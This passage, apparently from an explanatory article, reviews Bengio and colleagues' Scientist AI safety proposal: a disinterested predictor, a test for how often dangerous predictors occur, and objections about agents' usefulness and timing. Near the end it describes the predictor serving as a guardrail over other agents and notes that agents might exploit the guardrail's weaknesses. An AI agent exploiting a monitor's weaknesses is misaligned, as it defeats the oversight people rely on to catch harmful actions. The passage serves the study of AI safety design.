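The safety paper reports no experiments. It specifies what contextualization has to achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm. It cites a 2022 program by Tristan Deleu and colleagues, which learns a distribution over possible causal diagrams, as an early implementation of training towards a posterior. Fornasiere and colleagues say that work on the Scientist AI is under way and that LawZero is evaluating each component at increasing scales.

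Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test the bound. Researchers would train many predictors from different random settings, sort them into bands by training error, and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none would prove much less, because testing a few thousand networks couldn't detect a rate of one in a trillion.

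### Objections and replies

Critics of an earlier version of the design objected that it made predictions as if the system didn't exist. Its answers would then describe a slightly different world, where nobody read its forecasts, and where its chips, electricity and engineers were used for something else. The 2026 version largely meets this objection. The predictor can predict what would happen if the newspaper published a particular forecast, and it doesn't have to ignore the machine's electricity use. Estimating the effects of announcements accurately remains a practical problem.

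A second objection is that people will turn to agents because they are more useful. An agent can run experiments, ask for missing information and act on what it finds, and experiments are often the only way to tell a cause from a coincidence. A company that limits its AI to predictions may therefore fall behind one that doesn't. Bengio and colleagues reply that the whole system can still gather information and act, as long as code that people can inspect carries out the actions and the predictor stays disinterested. This is a fair answer to the claim that a disinterested predictor would be useless, but they also concede that many users will want the agent, the part of the system that has no guarantee.

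Critics also worry that the approach may arrive too late. Other companies already sell capable agents, while LawZero's full design calls for training a predictor from scratch on data that someone first has to contextualize. The safety paper gives no schedule. The plan to use the predictor as a guardrail for other companies' agents comes closest to a reply, since it wouldn't require anyone to stop building them. But a guardrail much less capable than the agent it checks might misunderstand what the agent was doing, and Bengio accepts that designers will have to stop agents from exploiting the guardrail's weaknesses.

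Retraining an existing language model on contextualized data would be quicker. Bengio and colleagues think such experiments could show whether their methods make a model safer and better at reasoning. But they don't start the Scientist AI itself from an existing model, and a model that has already learned to imitate people wouldn't have the random starting point that their bound relies on.
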